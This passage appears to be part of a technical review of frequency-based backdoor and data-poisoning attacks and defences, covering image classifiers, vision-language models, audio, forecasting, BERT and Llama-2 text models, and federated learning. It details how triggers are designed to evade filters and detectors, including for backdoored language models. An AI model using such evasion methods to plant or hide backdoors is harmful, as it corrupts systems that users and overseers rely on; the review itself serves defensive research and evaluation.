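An overall false-alarm rate can hide a large loss in one class. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 17% (8,500) of 50,000 clean images divided equally among ten classes. If half of the flagged images belong to one finely textured class, the defender discards 85% of that class (4,250 of 5,000 images) but only about 9% of the rest. A model trained on the remaining images would have few examples of that class, and those would be the smoothest ones. It might do badly on ordinary examples of the class, even if its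 average accuracy barely changed.

A clean-label attack is also harder to find by counting the flags in each class when clean images from some classes trigger the detector more often than those from others. If pictures of ferns normally produce more flags than pictures of aeroplanes, a high count for ferns is weak evidence of poison. The defender would need to know the normal flag rate for each class, which requires trusted images from each.

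The size of this effect is unknown. Zeng et al., Hammoud et al. and Yang et al. give false-alarm rates for whole datasets but not for separate classes. They tested images of everyday objects, faces and traffic signs. Medical scans, satellite images and photographs of closely related species would be a harder test, because their classes may differ mainly in fine texture. On such data, a detector could remove the images that are most useful for training the model.

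### Patterns that recur with a label

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually has to repeat a pattern across many images and pair it with the same label. Most real texture doesn't repeat this way, so a defender can look for the repetition even when no single image looks suspicious.

Suppose an attacker adds the same random pattern of +8 and −8 brightness levels to some images in a class. In a 32×32-pixel image, the pattern has an average power of 64/1,024 = 1/16 at each frequency. If the clean images have an average power of 1 at some fine frequency, the pattern raises a single image's power there by about 6% on average, which is much less than the normal variation between photographs.

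The defender can instead average the complex Fourier coefficients over the class, which preserves their phases. The fine details of unrelated pictures mostly cancel, leaving a power of about 1/5,000 = 0.0002. A pattern repeated in 500 of the images does not cancel and adds $(0.1\times0.25)^2\approx0.0006$, so the power of the average rises about fourfold. The same rise would appear at many fine frequencies but not in other classes.

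With only 20 poisoned images, however, the pattern would raise the power of the average by 0.5%, which chance variation would hide. The method also fails if the attacker uses an unrelated perturbation for each image, because the perturbations would largely cancel too.

A pattern that recurs with one label still doesn't prove that an attacker was responsible. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that, without any poisoning, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture could make an ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". Adding antlers similarly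 makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure strength by how quickly a model learns the feature as more examples contain it. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. Its strength is

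$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

To illustrate their measure of feature strength, researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, and flags the examples that contain the strongest feature, whatever its spatial frequency.

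If a natural feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, this detector will flag the natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a more effective trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent manipulation, but removing the natural feature may also remove information the model needs for its ordinary task.

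The US intelligence research agency IARPA encountered the same ambiguity in TrojAI, its programme on detecting backdoors in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural Trojans", shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data and that an attacker may be able to exploit. Its example is a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Grass is fine-grained, recurs across the images and predicts the label, although no attacker put it there.

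## What happens when the attacker avoids or spreads the frequencies?

An attacker who expects a frequency-based defence can move the poison to frequencies that the defence does not cover, or spread it across so many frequencies that no single filter removes it. Researchers have made both approaches work. Most versions have a drawback for the attacker, such as needing more poisoned images, a more visible change or access to the training process. Some also become detectable once the defender retrains the detector on them.

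### Smooth triggers

After building their detector, Zeng and colleagues designed a trigger to evade it. Blurring existing patterns worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, five blurred patterns had an average attack success rate of 75.54% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.29%, from 85.50% for an unpoisoned network. The researchers therefore used a trained classifier to search for a smooth pattern that pushes many images towards one label. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84.54%.

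This trigger's spectrum resembles that of a natural image, yet the attack reached about 95% success within the first pass through the data, when training accuracy was still below 30%. A pattern evidently doesn't need high frequencies to be easy to learn. Unlike a plain white square, however, this trigger has to be found by a search that requires a trained classifier and suitable images.

Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on one blurred pattern. It recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but missed the other blurred patterns and the smooth trigger. Fine-tuning on the smooth trigger worked better. The detector recognised that trigger with 82.49% accuracy and caught 89.37% of images with blurred triggers it had never seen. Their explanation is that images with the smooth trigger lie closest to clean images in the detector's internal representation, so a boundary that separates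 these two groups also separates the easier cases.

The 82.49% is an overall accuracy, so it includes errors on clean images. Zeng and colleagues also report that the detector cut the smooth trigger's overall success rate to 19.72%. If that figure is the share of triggered inputs that the detector missed, the detector also wrongly flagged about 15% of clean images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about three in five flagged images would then be clean.

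Screening the training set as well lowered the success rate only to 18.03%. On the same reading, the new model still gave the attacker's label to about 89% of the triggered inputs that got past the detector. About 1,000 of 5,000 poisoned training images would have passed the screening, and those were apparently enough to plant the backdoor.

### Triggers placed in chosen bands

Other attacks write the trigger directly into selected frequency coefficients. Early examples include Hammoud and Ghanem's CYO (2021), FTrojan and FIBA, which uses low frequencies. FREAK caught at least 90% of the images from each attack, so choosing the frequencies does not by itself hide a trigger from a detector that examines the model's response.

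Placing a trigger in the low frequencies can also make it more visible, because natural images have so much energy there. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) tested FIBA on CIFAR-10 and measured an attack success rate of 65.85%. The published signal-to-noise ratio implies that FIBA changed a typical pixel by about 43 brightness levels out of 255.

Their own attack takes coefficients from a real image of the target class, choosing those that seem to influence a preliminary model most, and limits the change to each pixel. It succeeded 89.29% of the time on CIFAR-10, with a typical change of about 4 levels. The attacker doesn't need the victim's model but has to train the preliminary one on clean data. Hiding the trigger in the pixels also conflicts with keeping it in the spectrum. When the attacker selected too many frequencies, success on CIFAR-10 fell, possibly because the pixel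 limit altered the coefficients again.

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) extended the idea to vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. Its trigger mixes some of another picture's amplitudes into an image but keeps the image's own phases, so objects stay in place. A backdoored model then inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal answer. Across three models, the attack succeeded 98.4% to 99.8% of the time on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, and 54.5% to 89.3% of the time on the more varied COCO photographs.

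The table compares three detectors. Spectral Signatures looks for outliers in the model's internal features, Beatrix examines correlations among those features, and STRIP overlays other images on the input and checks whether the output stays unusually stable. Each entry gives the detection rate with the false-alarm rate set to about 5%, followed by the AUROC in brackets.

| Detector | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
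|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 12.2% (0.583) | 4.4% (0.485) | 7.6% (0.463) |
| Beatrix | 57.6% (0.990) | 21.6% (0.810) | 5.0% (0.578) |
| STRIP | 60.0% (0.870) | 50.6% (0.842) | 34.4% (0.433) |

For STRIP on LLaVA, the actual false-alarm rate was 53.1%, so the 34.4% detection rate is worse than guessing. The two Beatrix results for BLIP-2 cannot both describe the same images, because a detector that catches 57.6% of triggered images at a 5% false-alarm rate can have an AUROC of at most 0.979.

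None of these detectors uses Fourier or cosine coefficients. Prodhan and colleagues call their attack highly resistant to "spectral feature-based detection", but their evidence comes from Spectral Signatures. How well a frequency-based detector would do against FreqDoor is unknown.

Filtering gave mixed results. On Flickr8k, Gaussian blur cut the attack's success rate on LLaVA from 98.4% to 8.5%, but it only cut the rate on InstructBLIP from 99.8% to 75.9%. JPEG compression left the success rate between 53.2% and 64.0% on all three models.

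Prodhan and colleagues also tested the trigger's frequency bands separately. The low-frequency part alone succeeded 50.4% to 56.0% of the time, and the middle and high parts at most 4.0%. They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies. But the low-frequency part had roughly 70 times the energy of the high-frequency part, which alone might explain the result. It changed a typical pixel by about 9 levels, compared with about 1 for the high-frequency part.

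This attack has demanding requirements. The full trigger changes a typical pixel by about 10 levels, the attacker controls the fine-tuning, and poisoned examples make up 40% of the data. A dishonest model supplier could meet these requirements, but a stranger who posts pictures for web crawlers could not.

### Spreading a perturbation over the whole spectrum

FUSE, a method by Cai and colleagues for making unlearnable examples, is meant to work whichever frequencies the trainer removes. A small network generates the perturbation for each image. During this generator's training, FUSE repeatedly removes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed images, and the generator is trained to keep the label easy for a surrogate classifier to predict from what remains. A shortcut confined to one band would fail whenever that band was removed, so the generator has to place usable shortcuts in several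 bands.

A second term rewards an even spread of energy. Let $P(u,v)$ be the share of the perturbation's energy at each frequency. The spectral entropy is

$$\mathcal H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v).$$

For a 32×32 image, an even spread has an entropy of $\ln 1{,}024\approx6.9$. A perturbation confined to the roughly 200 coefficients that the usual low-pass filter keeps could reach at most $\ln 200\approx5.3$. The entropy term discourages such concentration, but an even spread alone would not make a useful poison, since random noise is also evenly spread. The method also uses cross-band guidance, which trains the coarse part of the altered image to produce the same predictions as the fine part and limits visible distortion.

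A ResNet-18 trained on low-pass-filtered FUSE images was 10.13% accurate on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 4.45% on CIFAR-100 and 10.98% on SVHN. Cai and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time and repeated the CIFAR-10 test. Removing the masking component had the largest effect, raising accuracy to 57.35%, compared with 17.00% without cross-band guidance and 15.13% without the entropy term.

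Spreading the perturbation across frequencies took surprisingly small pixel changes and little computing time. With a limit of 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255, accuracy after low-pass filtering was still only 15.53%. At the published speed, training the generator on CIFAR-10 takes about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

JPEG compression was more effective. The low-pass filter and JPEG at quality 10 together restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images treated the same way. Accuracy was 35.16% at quality 20, 25.41% at quality 50 and 10.98% at quality 90. Cai and colleagues describe these results as near random guessing "across a wide range of JPEG quality levels", but this is true only of mild compression. At quality 10, FUSE protected the images no better than PUE, an older method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, the same treatment gave 5.70%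 accuracy, against 54.60% for clean images, so strong compression may not help much with larger photographs.

FUSE also has limits unrelated to filtering. When it protected 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a model trained on the full set was 82.93% accurate, compared with 82.64% for a model trained only on the clean 10%. The protected images contributed almost nothing, as their owners wanted, but the company training the model still had a fairly good classifier. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on fully protected data lowered its accuracy only from 90.52% to 86.24%.

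Cai and colleagues call FUSE a class-wise method, meaning that it gives similar perturbations to images of the same class. If that is right, averaging the Fourier coefficients over the images in each class might expose the shared pattern, even though no single frequency band stands out.

### Removing the checkerboard, and making it coarser

The checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues alternates at every pixel, so it should be easy to filter out. They first tested a notch filter, which removes one narrow component and leaves the rest of the image alone. The filter measures how strongly an image matches the checkerboard and subtracts that much of the pattern. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was unharmed, at 94.72%, while attack success fell from 95.72% to 50.04%. When the attacker doubled the strength of the trigger at test time, attack success rose to 89.19%.

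A success rate of 50% is higher than expected. If a checkerboard $Q$ is added to an image $x$ at strength $\alpha$, subtracting the whole measured checkerboard component from $x+\alpha Q$ leaves exactly the same image as subtracting it from $x$. The trigger should survive only where pixels were already too close to black or white to take the full change. Doubling the trigger's strength increases this clipping, which may explain why success rose again. If so, a filter that measured the pattern separately in small regions might work much better.

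Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary blurring on CIFAR-10, and then a coarser checkerboard made of 2×2 blocks. By the earlier separability argument, a coarser pattern is harder to learn, so to compensate they poisoned 100 images instead of 20. The share of the pattern's amplitude that each filter leaves follows from the filter's weights. The Gaussian filters all use a 3×3-pixel window, and $\sigma$ is in pixels.

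| Filter | Fine pattern: amplitude left | Fine pattern: attack success | Coarse pattern: amplitude left | Coarse pattern: attack success | Coarse pattern, doubled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ | 33% | 95.97% | 62% | 43.50% | 90.91% |
| Plain 3×3 average | 11% | 65.07% | 11% | 23.92% | 81.17% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=2$ | 8% | 0.85% | 13% | 51.31% | 98.42% |
| Plain 5×5 average | 4% | 1.18% | 4% | 15.30% | 72.64% |
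| Gaussian, $\sigma=1$ | 1% | 0.67% | 20% | 70.84% | 99.84% |

The fine pattern failed completely when 8% or less of its amplitude survived the blur, but still worked well at 11%. A blur with $\sigma=1$ removed the pattern most thoroughly and lowered clean accuracy by only about 1.5 points. Raising $\sigma$ to 2 removed less of the pattern, because a 3×3 window is too small for a blur that wide and the filter becomes almost a plain average.

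Against the two stronger Gaussian filters, the coarse pattern brought the attack's success rate back up to between 51% and 71%, and to nearly 100% when doubled. But it did much worse than the fine pattern against the weakest blur and the 3×3 average, despite using five times as many poisoned images. An attacker therefore has to guess how strongly the defender will blur. These tests changed both the pattern and the number of poisoned images, so they don't show how much of the recovery came from coarseness alone.

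The simplest frequency filter set the 16 highest-frequency DCT coefficients, out of 1,024 in each colour channel, to zero. This reduced the fine pattern's success rate to 1.18% with no loss of clean accuracy, but the coarse pattern still succeeded 51.54% of the time.

JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the fine pattern's success rate below 1%, even when the attacker doubled the pattern's strength at test time. The loss of high frequencies alone does not easily explain this. In a flat area, JPEG at quality 85 would round the checkerboard's largest coefficient from about 66 to 60, barely weakening it. The coarse pattern at its original strength succeeded 3.10% of the time at quality 50 and 47.54% at quality 85.

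### Backdoors that survive compression

Shared datasets often go through lossy compression before training, even when it isn't intended as a defence. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* measured how a neural-network codec affected several triggers. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell to 12.53% for FTrojan and to 44.17% for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. The warping attack WaNet still reached 77.58%.

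The paper then considers an attacker who controls the compression. Many encoders can use more of the file for some parts of a picture than for others. The attacker used this to preserve the parts that matter to the trigger, which raised FTrojan's success rate to 94.91% and BppAttack's to 96.23%. The recipient uses an ordinary decoder and sees a normal picture.

These repaired triggers differ somewhat from the originals. In a separate test, the repaired FTrojan succeeded 83.77% of the time. When the attacker left out FTrojan's own pattern and kept only the uneven compression, the success rate was 42.13%. The model had apparently learned the compression as part of the trigger.

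The paper's second attack, CAA, relies on this effect alone. It makes some regions of the picture slightly sharper than others, and the model learns the arrangement. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, and blurring the test images with a small Gaussian filter lowered this only to 98.72%, probably because differences in sharpness between fairly large regions remain after a mild blur.

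A defender can compress the images again. On the German traffic signs, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the repaired FTrojan's success rate to 17.87%, but CAA's was still 88.87% or 95.65%, depending on the arrangement of regions.

The main drawback for the attacker is needing control over how images are compressed. Someone who uploads a few photographs to a website usually can't control how the site compresses them, let alone how it compresses other people's. When repairing an existing trigger, the attacker also compresses the clean images unevenly, to try to keep the model from learning the uneven compression as a new trigger. This approach suits someone who supplies the complete dataset. The repaired FTrojan files were also about 31% larger than normally compressed ones, which a defender might notice. For CAA, the increase was only 3%.

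### Do these attacks defeat the defence or raise its price?

Once a filter is published, attackers know its cut-off and can put the poison on the other side of it. Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger avoided high frequencies and lost almost none of its strength. FUSE withstood every low-pass cut-off in its tests with little extra effort. A fixed low-pass filter therefore offers little protection against attackers who know the filter in advance and can compute a suitable pattern.

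The checkerboard results support the other reading, that the defence makes the attacker poison more images. Without any filter, Yang and colleagues reached 74.41% success on CIFAR-10 by poisoning a single image. Against a blur with a $\sigma$ of 1, they needed the coarse pattern and 100 poisoned images to reach 70.84%. But 100 images are only 0.2% of the dataset, and an attacker who can supply one may well be able to supply a hundred. The blur also lowers the model's accuracy by 1.5 points.

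The added difficulty of evading a filter matters most for attackers with little access. Someone who can add only a handful of images may have no practical way to get past a strong blur. The supplier of a dataset or a trained model can choose the poisoning rate, the compression and sometimes the training procedure, so filtering is a much smaller obstacle for them.

Doubling the trigger's amplitude at test time requires no extra poisoned images, but it quadruples the trigger's energy, which should make the input easier to detect. A defender who filters the training set and also screens incoming images would force the attacker to choose between a faint trigger that may fail and a strong one that may be caught. Yang and colleagues tested these defences separately.

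### What a fair adaptive test needs

An adaptive test should give the attacker the defender's whole procedure, including the filter settings and detection threshold, and let the attacker design the poison against it. Most of the attacks above do not meet this standard. Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger avoids high frequencies in general, but they did not optimize it against the detector itself. An attacker who knew about the retraining and searched for a new trigger might therefore reduce the retrained detector's accuracy below 82.49%.

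Experiments should also let the defender respond to the attacker. A detector trained on old triggers will often miss a new one, but this shows only that its training data did not cover the new trigger. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* warns that its linear Fourier detector's failure to transfer to another attack does not establish resistance to every adaptive detector. Experimenters should report how each side performs after seeing the other's latest move, and state who moves last. With unlearnable examples, the trainer usually moves last, because they can choose a treatment after downloading the images.

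Experimenters should test the original and adapted versions of the attack with the same number of poisoned images, the same limit on visible change and the same trigger strength at test time. If the adapted version needs higher values, they should vary each quantity separately to show how much the defence raises it. They should also test the adapted triggers on a model trained on clean data, because a strong enough pattern can cause errors without any backdoor.

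Experimenters should report a detector's false alarms at a threshold fixed before the test. They then have to remove the flagged images, train a new model on the rest, and measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate. Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger shows why they need to test the retrained model, since a detector that removes four fifths of the poison may leave the backdoor nearly intact.

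## Does the approach work on audio, time series, text and model updates?

Frequency analysis has a clear basis for audio and time series because they are signals, like images. Text has no spatial frequency, so methods for text and for model updates transform something else, such as gradients, training losses or weights. Several of these methods find nearly all the poison in published tests, although the Fourier or cosine transform may not be the reason.

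A Fourier transform measures how quickly values change along an ordered list, so its result depends on the order. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys both the picture and its spectrum. But renumbering the words in a language model's vocabulary, with matching changes to its weights, changes the spectrum of the weights without affecting the model's behaviour.

| What the method transforms | What neighbouring entries are | Does their order carry meaning? |
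|---|---|---|
| A recording or a series of sensor readings | Successive moments | Yes |
| The function that a model computes | Similar inputs | Yes |
| The loss on one example during training | Successive passes through the data | Yes |
| The gradient from one example | Weights with neighbouring index numbers | Mostly not |
| The weights that a participant sends | Weights with neighbouring index numbers | Mostly not |

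### Sound and sensor readings

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, and its frequencies are ordinary pitches. A spectrogram shows how these pitches change over time. A program makes one by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and taking the Fourier transform of each. At 16,000 readings a second, a common rate for speech, a 25-millisecond window holds 400 readings and can separate pitches 40 hertz (cycles per second) apart.

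Sound gives the defender one advantage over images. People hear nothing above about 20,000 hertz, so a low-pass filter can remove a trigger above that limit without affecting any audible sound. A recording with 16,000 readings a second cannot represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so it cannot contain such a trigger at its original pitch. However, the defender has to filter before reducing the rate to 16,000, because otherwise a tone at 21,000 hertz turns into an audible false tone at 5,000 hertz.

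An attacker can avoid this defence by using audible sound. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues blended a cough into 3% of the spoken commands used for training, and the trained model classified 97.25% of commands with the cough as "stop". Coughs and speech share many frequencies, so a filter strong enough to remove the cough would also damage the words. Audible triggers present much the same overlap problem as triggers in photographs.

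There is little evidence on any kind of defence for time-series forecasting. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first systematic evaluation of backdoor defences for forecasting. In the attacks studied, the attacker overwrites a few readings with a trigger and the readings just after them with a chosen pattern, so the model learns to predict that pattern whenever the trigger appears. One of the attacks uses frequency analysis to design its trigger.

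Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences from classification, none of which inspects the Fourier coefficients of the series. On traffic data, three training defences that filter out whole samples scored between 0.495 and 0.539, on a scale where 1 is best and 0.5 means no net benefit. Detectors that check inputs to a trained model did no better, with AUROCs between 0.300 and 0.614 across three datasets.

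They give two reasons. The attacker poisoned only 30% of the channels (the separate sensors), so a score for the whole sample mostly reflected clean channels. The model's loss on poisoned stretches also soon resembled its loss on clean ones, so methods that look for examples the model learns unusually fast fail. Their defence, TimeGuard, selects reliable channels instead of whole samples and scored 0.868 and 0.808 against two attacks. It does not use a Fourier transform either.

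A frequency-based detector for forecasting seems possible, because overwriting a few readings usually leaves a jump at each end, as a pasted square does in a photograph. But each input in these tests had only 12 readings per channel, which can hold at most six cycles, and road accidents and sudden storms also produce jumps.

### Function frequency

Language models turn words into numbers, but the numbering of the vocabulary is arbitrary, so a spectrum of word numbers would mean nothing. (A model that also takes pictures, like those that FreqDoor attacks, still has image frequencies to inspect.) Researchers have looked instead at function frequency, which is how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. For a model $f$, the Fourier transform over all possible inputs $x$ is

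$$\hat f(k)=\int f(x)\,e^{-ik\cdot x}\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is a whole input written as a list of numbers, and $k$ is a list with the same number of entries. The magnitude of $k$ as a vector gives the function frequency. If the inputs are images, $k$ can be drawn as an image too, and the fineness of that image gives the spatial frequency to which the function responds.

A trigger's spatial frequency can differ completely from the function frequency of the model that detects it. The checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues has the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, but a model can detect it with a score that rises steadily as the pattern gets stronger. Because that score changes gradually, its function frequency is low.

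Neural networks often learn low function frequencies first, a tendency known as the frequency principle or spectral bias. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, analyse it for models that add up fixed functions with trainable weights. Gradient descent then shrinks each independent part of the error by a constant factor at every step:

$$e_j^{(t)}=(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t\,e_j^{(0)},$$

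where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_j$ depends on the fixed functions. If $\eta\lambda_j$ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the error remains after 50 steps. If it is 0.01, about 60% remains. In common cases the slower part has the higher frequency, but Wang and Gu stress that lower frequencies do not always converge faster.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, applied this idea to text. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor triggered by rare letter groups such as "cf" or by a fixed sentence. They then split the model's outputs into a part that varies slowly across inputs and a part that varies quickly. On triggered reviews, nearly all the output was in the slow part throughout training, and the quick part was typically about a hundredth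 as large as on clean reviews. The model also learned the backdoor sooner than it learned to classify clean reviews.

The proposed explanation is that a backdoor maps many different inputs to one output, while the ordinary task has to give similar-looking reviews different labels. This is plausible, but the measurement partly guarantees the result. All the triggered reviews have the same target label, so the correct function on them is a constant, which has no high frequencies. Clean reviews with a single label would have a constant target too. The measurement also leaves out how the output changes when someone adds "cf" to a review, and that change can be abrupt.

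### Holding back the backdoor during training

The defence that Wu and colleagues built on this finding, MuScleLoRA, has three parts. The first is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction to them. This leaves the model less spare capacity to learn a backdoor. The second multiplies values inside the correction by a range of scaling factors $S$:

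$$h=W_0x+R\,(Lx\odot S),$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the trained matrices and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The reasoning is that stretching the input lowers the frequency a model has to learn. The function $\sin 12x$, for example, becomes $\sin 3z$ if the model receives $z=4x$. The aim is to help the model learn the higher-frequency clean task before the backdoor.

The third part needs a few dozen examples known to be clean. At each step, the defender computes a gradient $g$ from the suspect data and a gradient $g_c$ from the clean examples, then combines them:

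$$g_a=\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad \hat g=(1-\mu)\,g_a+\mu\,g.$$

The vector $g_a$ always points along the clean gradient, even when the two gradients point in different directions. The weight $\mu$ starts at zero and rises during training, so the suspect data gradually gain influence.

With BERT, the attack success rate averaged about 11% across four text-classification datasets and four kinds of trigger. It averaged about 23% on the film reviews and was highest, at 33.22%, when the trigger rewrote each review in a particular style. The next table shows what each part contributed on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, when the trigger was a fixed sentence.

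| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.75% | 100% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 89.05% | 100% |
| Low-rank adaptation and scaling | 89.55% | 99.94% |
| Clean gradients | 92.65% | 100% |
| Low-rank adaptation and clean gradients | 84.85% | 4.07% |
| All three | 87.72% | 3.90% |

The backdoor failed only when the defender combined low-rank adaptation with clean gradients. Scaling, the part based on frequency, had almost no effect on the backdoor but recovered about three points of accuracy. Even that gain may have little to do with frequency. The correction is linear, so the matrix $R$ could absorb the factors $S$, and the unscaled version can represent any correction that the scaled version can. The factors instead change how fast training moves in different directions.

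MuScleLoRA did much worse on question answering, where the model writes its own answers. Some of the same researchers report this in a later paper, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). With rare letter groups as the trigger, MuScleLoRA stopped the backdoor on FreebaseQA but cut accuracy from 63.45% to 39.85%. On CoQA, whose questions come with a passage to read, the backdoor still worked 85.54% of the time.

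### Clustering the gradients of single examples

The later paper proposes a filter, GraCeFul, which examines the training set before training. Its steps are:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the model's output layer. This is a matrix with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary.
2. Take the two-dimensional DCT of the matrix and keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the coefficients.
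3. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on the language model Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned. In all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, the attack success rate fell to 0% and accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model. On FreebaseQA, the filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On WebQA, it missed 11% to 13% of the poisoned examples, but too few remained to plant the backdoor. Filtering CoQA took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary training.

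A filter that always discards the smaller cluster removes clean examples when nobody has poisoned the data. It also fails if most of the examples are poisoned.

The DCT seems less important than the choice of gradient. For one example, the gradient of the output layer is, apart from a constant factor,

$$G=\sum_t (p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top},$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal state before token $t$ of the answer, $p_t$ lists the probabilities it gives to each possible token, and $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. In these tests, every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence, which told the reader to click on a link. All the poisoned gradients therefore had large entries in the same rows, for the tokens in that sentence. This alone could make them cluster, whatever the order of the rows. An attacker who varied the wording of the malicious answers might be harder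 to catch.

The DCT cannot itself create a separation because it preserves distances and angles between matrices. Clustering all the coefficients with such measures would give the same result as clustering the raw gradients. Only step 2 changes the result, by removing 63 out of every 64 coefficients. The remaining coefficients are best understood as a compressed summary of the gradient, since the numbering of the rows and columns is largely arbitrary. The ablation study changed the layer and the clustering algorithm but kept the DCT. When the filter used the first layer instead of the last, it failed, and the backdoors worked 60% to 99% of the time.

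### A detector based on singular values

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, measure what they call the "spectral entropy" of a gradient, but they use no Fourier or cosine transform. "Spectral" refers to singular values here, as it does in Spectral Signatures. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values $\sigma_j$ give the strengths of these patterns. GradSentry takes a corner of the output-layer gradient, finds the 16 largest singular values and calculates

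$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l}.$$

The result is near 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Reordering the rows or columns of that corner would change a DCT but not this result.

Poisoned examples had higher entropy. Zhao and colleagues argue that such an example has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference, since the attack added a sentence to every poisoned answer. Each token adds one column-times-row product to the gradient, so if the loss covers only the answer, a longer answer can spread the gradient over more directions.

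GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in 16 tests, where GraCeFul missed some, but it raised more false alarms. With rare letter groups as triggers on WebQA, its F1 score of 71.50% implies that about 44% of the examples it flagged were clean, and that it wrongly flagged roughly 9% of all clean examples. Because GradSentry scores each example separately, it doesn't need poisoned examples to be in the minority. Zhao and colleagues report that it works at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

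### The loss on each example over time

TellTale, a method Gao and colleagues presented in 2025, applies to any model trained with a loss. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the loss on every example after each pass, and keeps only the losses recorded after the validation loss has levelled off. A small neural network compresses each example's remaining losses, a Fourier transform turns the result into amplitudes and phases, and a clustering algorithm flags examples outside any dense group. The algorithm does not have to split the data into two groups, so it can leave a clean dataset almost intact.

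| Data | Trigger | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | Small square | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 images | Narcissus, a clean-label trigger | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Spoken commands | Cough | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | Random noise | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | Misspelled word | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Short questions | The word "Do" at the start | 95.44% | 0.38% |
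| Faces, with age to predict | White square | 100% | 0.04% |

These are very good results for such different kinds of data, though three of the detection rates are slightly below the 95.52% minimum the abstract gives for all evaluations. False alarms still matter when poison is rare. The Narcissus attack needed to poison only 25 of the 50,000 images. The method would catch 24 of them but also flag about 305 clean ones. It flagged 1.24% of the images in a CIFAR-10 training set with no poison.

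TellTale has better evidence for its transform than the gradient methods. Without the Fourier step, detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.30% and false alarms rose to 40.10%. Converting the coefficients to amplitudes and phases also changes the distances between examples, while a plain DCT leaves them unchanged. The losses also have a natural order in time, and Gao and colleagues found that they fluctuate differently for clean and poisoned examples.

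But removing the compression network did almost as much damage, with 85.17% detection and 35.30% false alarms. The network also comes before the Fourier transform and outputs a list of learned features instead of a sequence of losses, so the detector's frequencies do not directly measure how fast the loss fluctuates from one pass to the next.

### Weights from many participants

In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting weights to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, so it cannot screen it for poisoned examples. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) takes the DCT of each participant's weights, keeps the lowest-frequency eighth or so of the coefficients, and clusters the participants by the angles between their lists of coefficients. The server then averages only the weights from the largest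 cluster.

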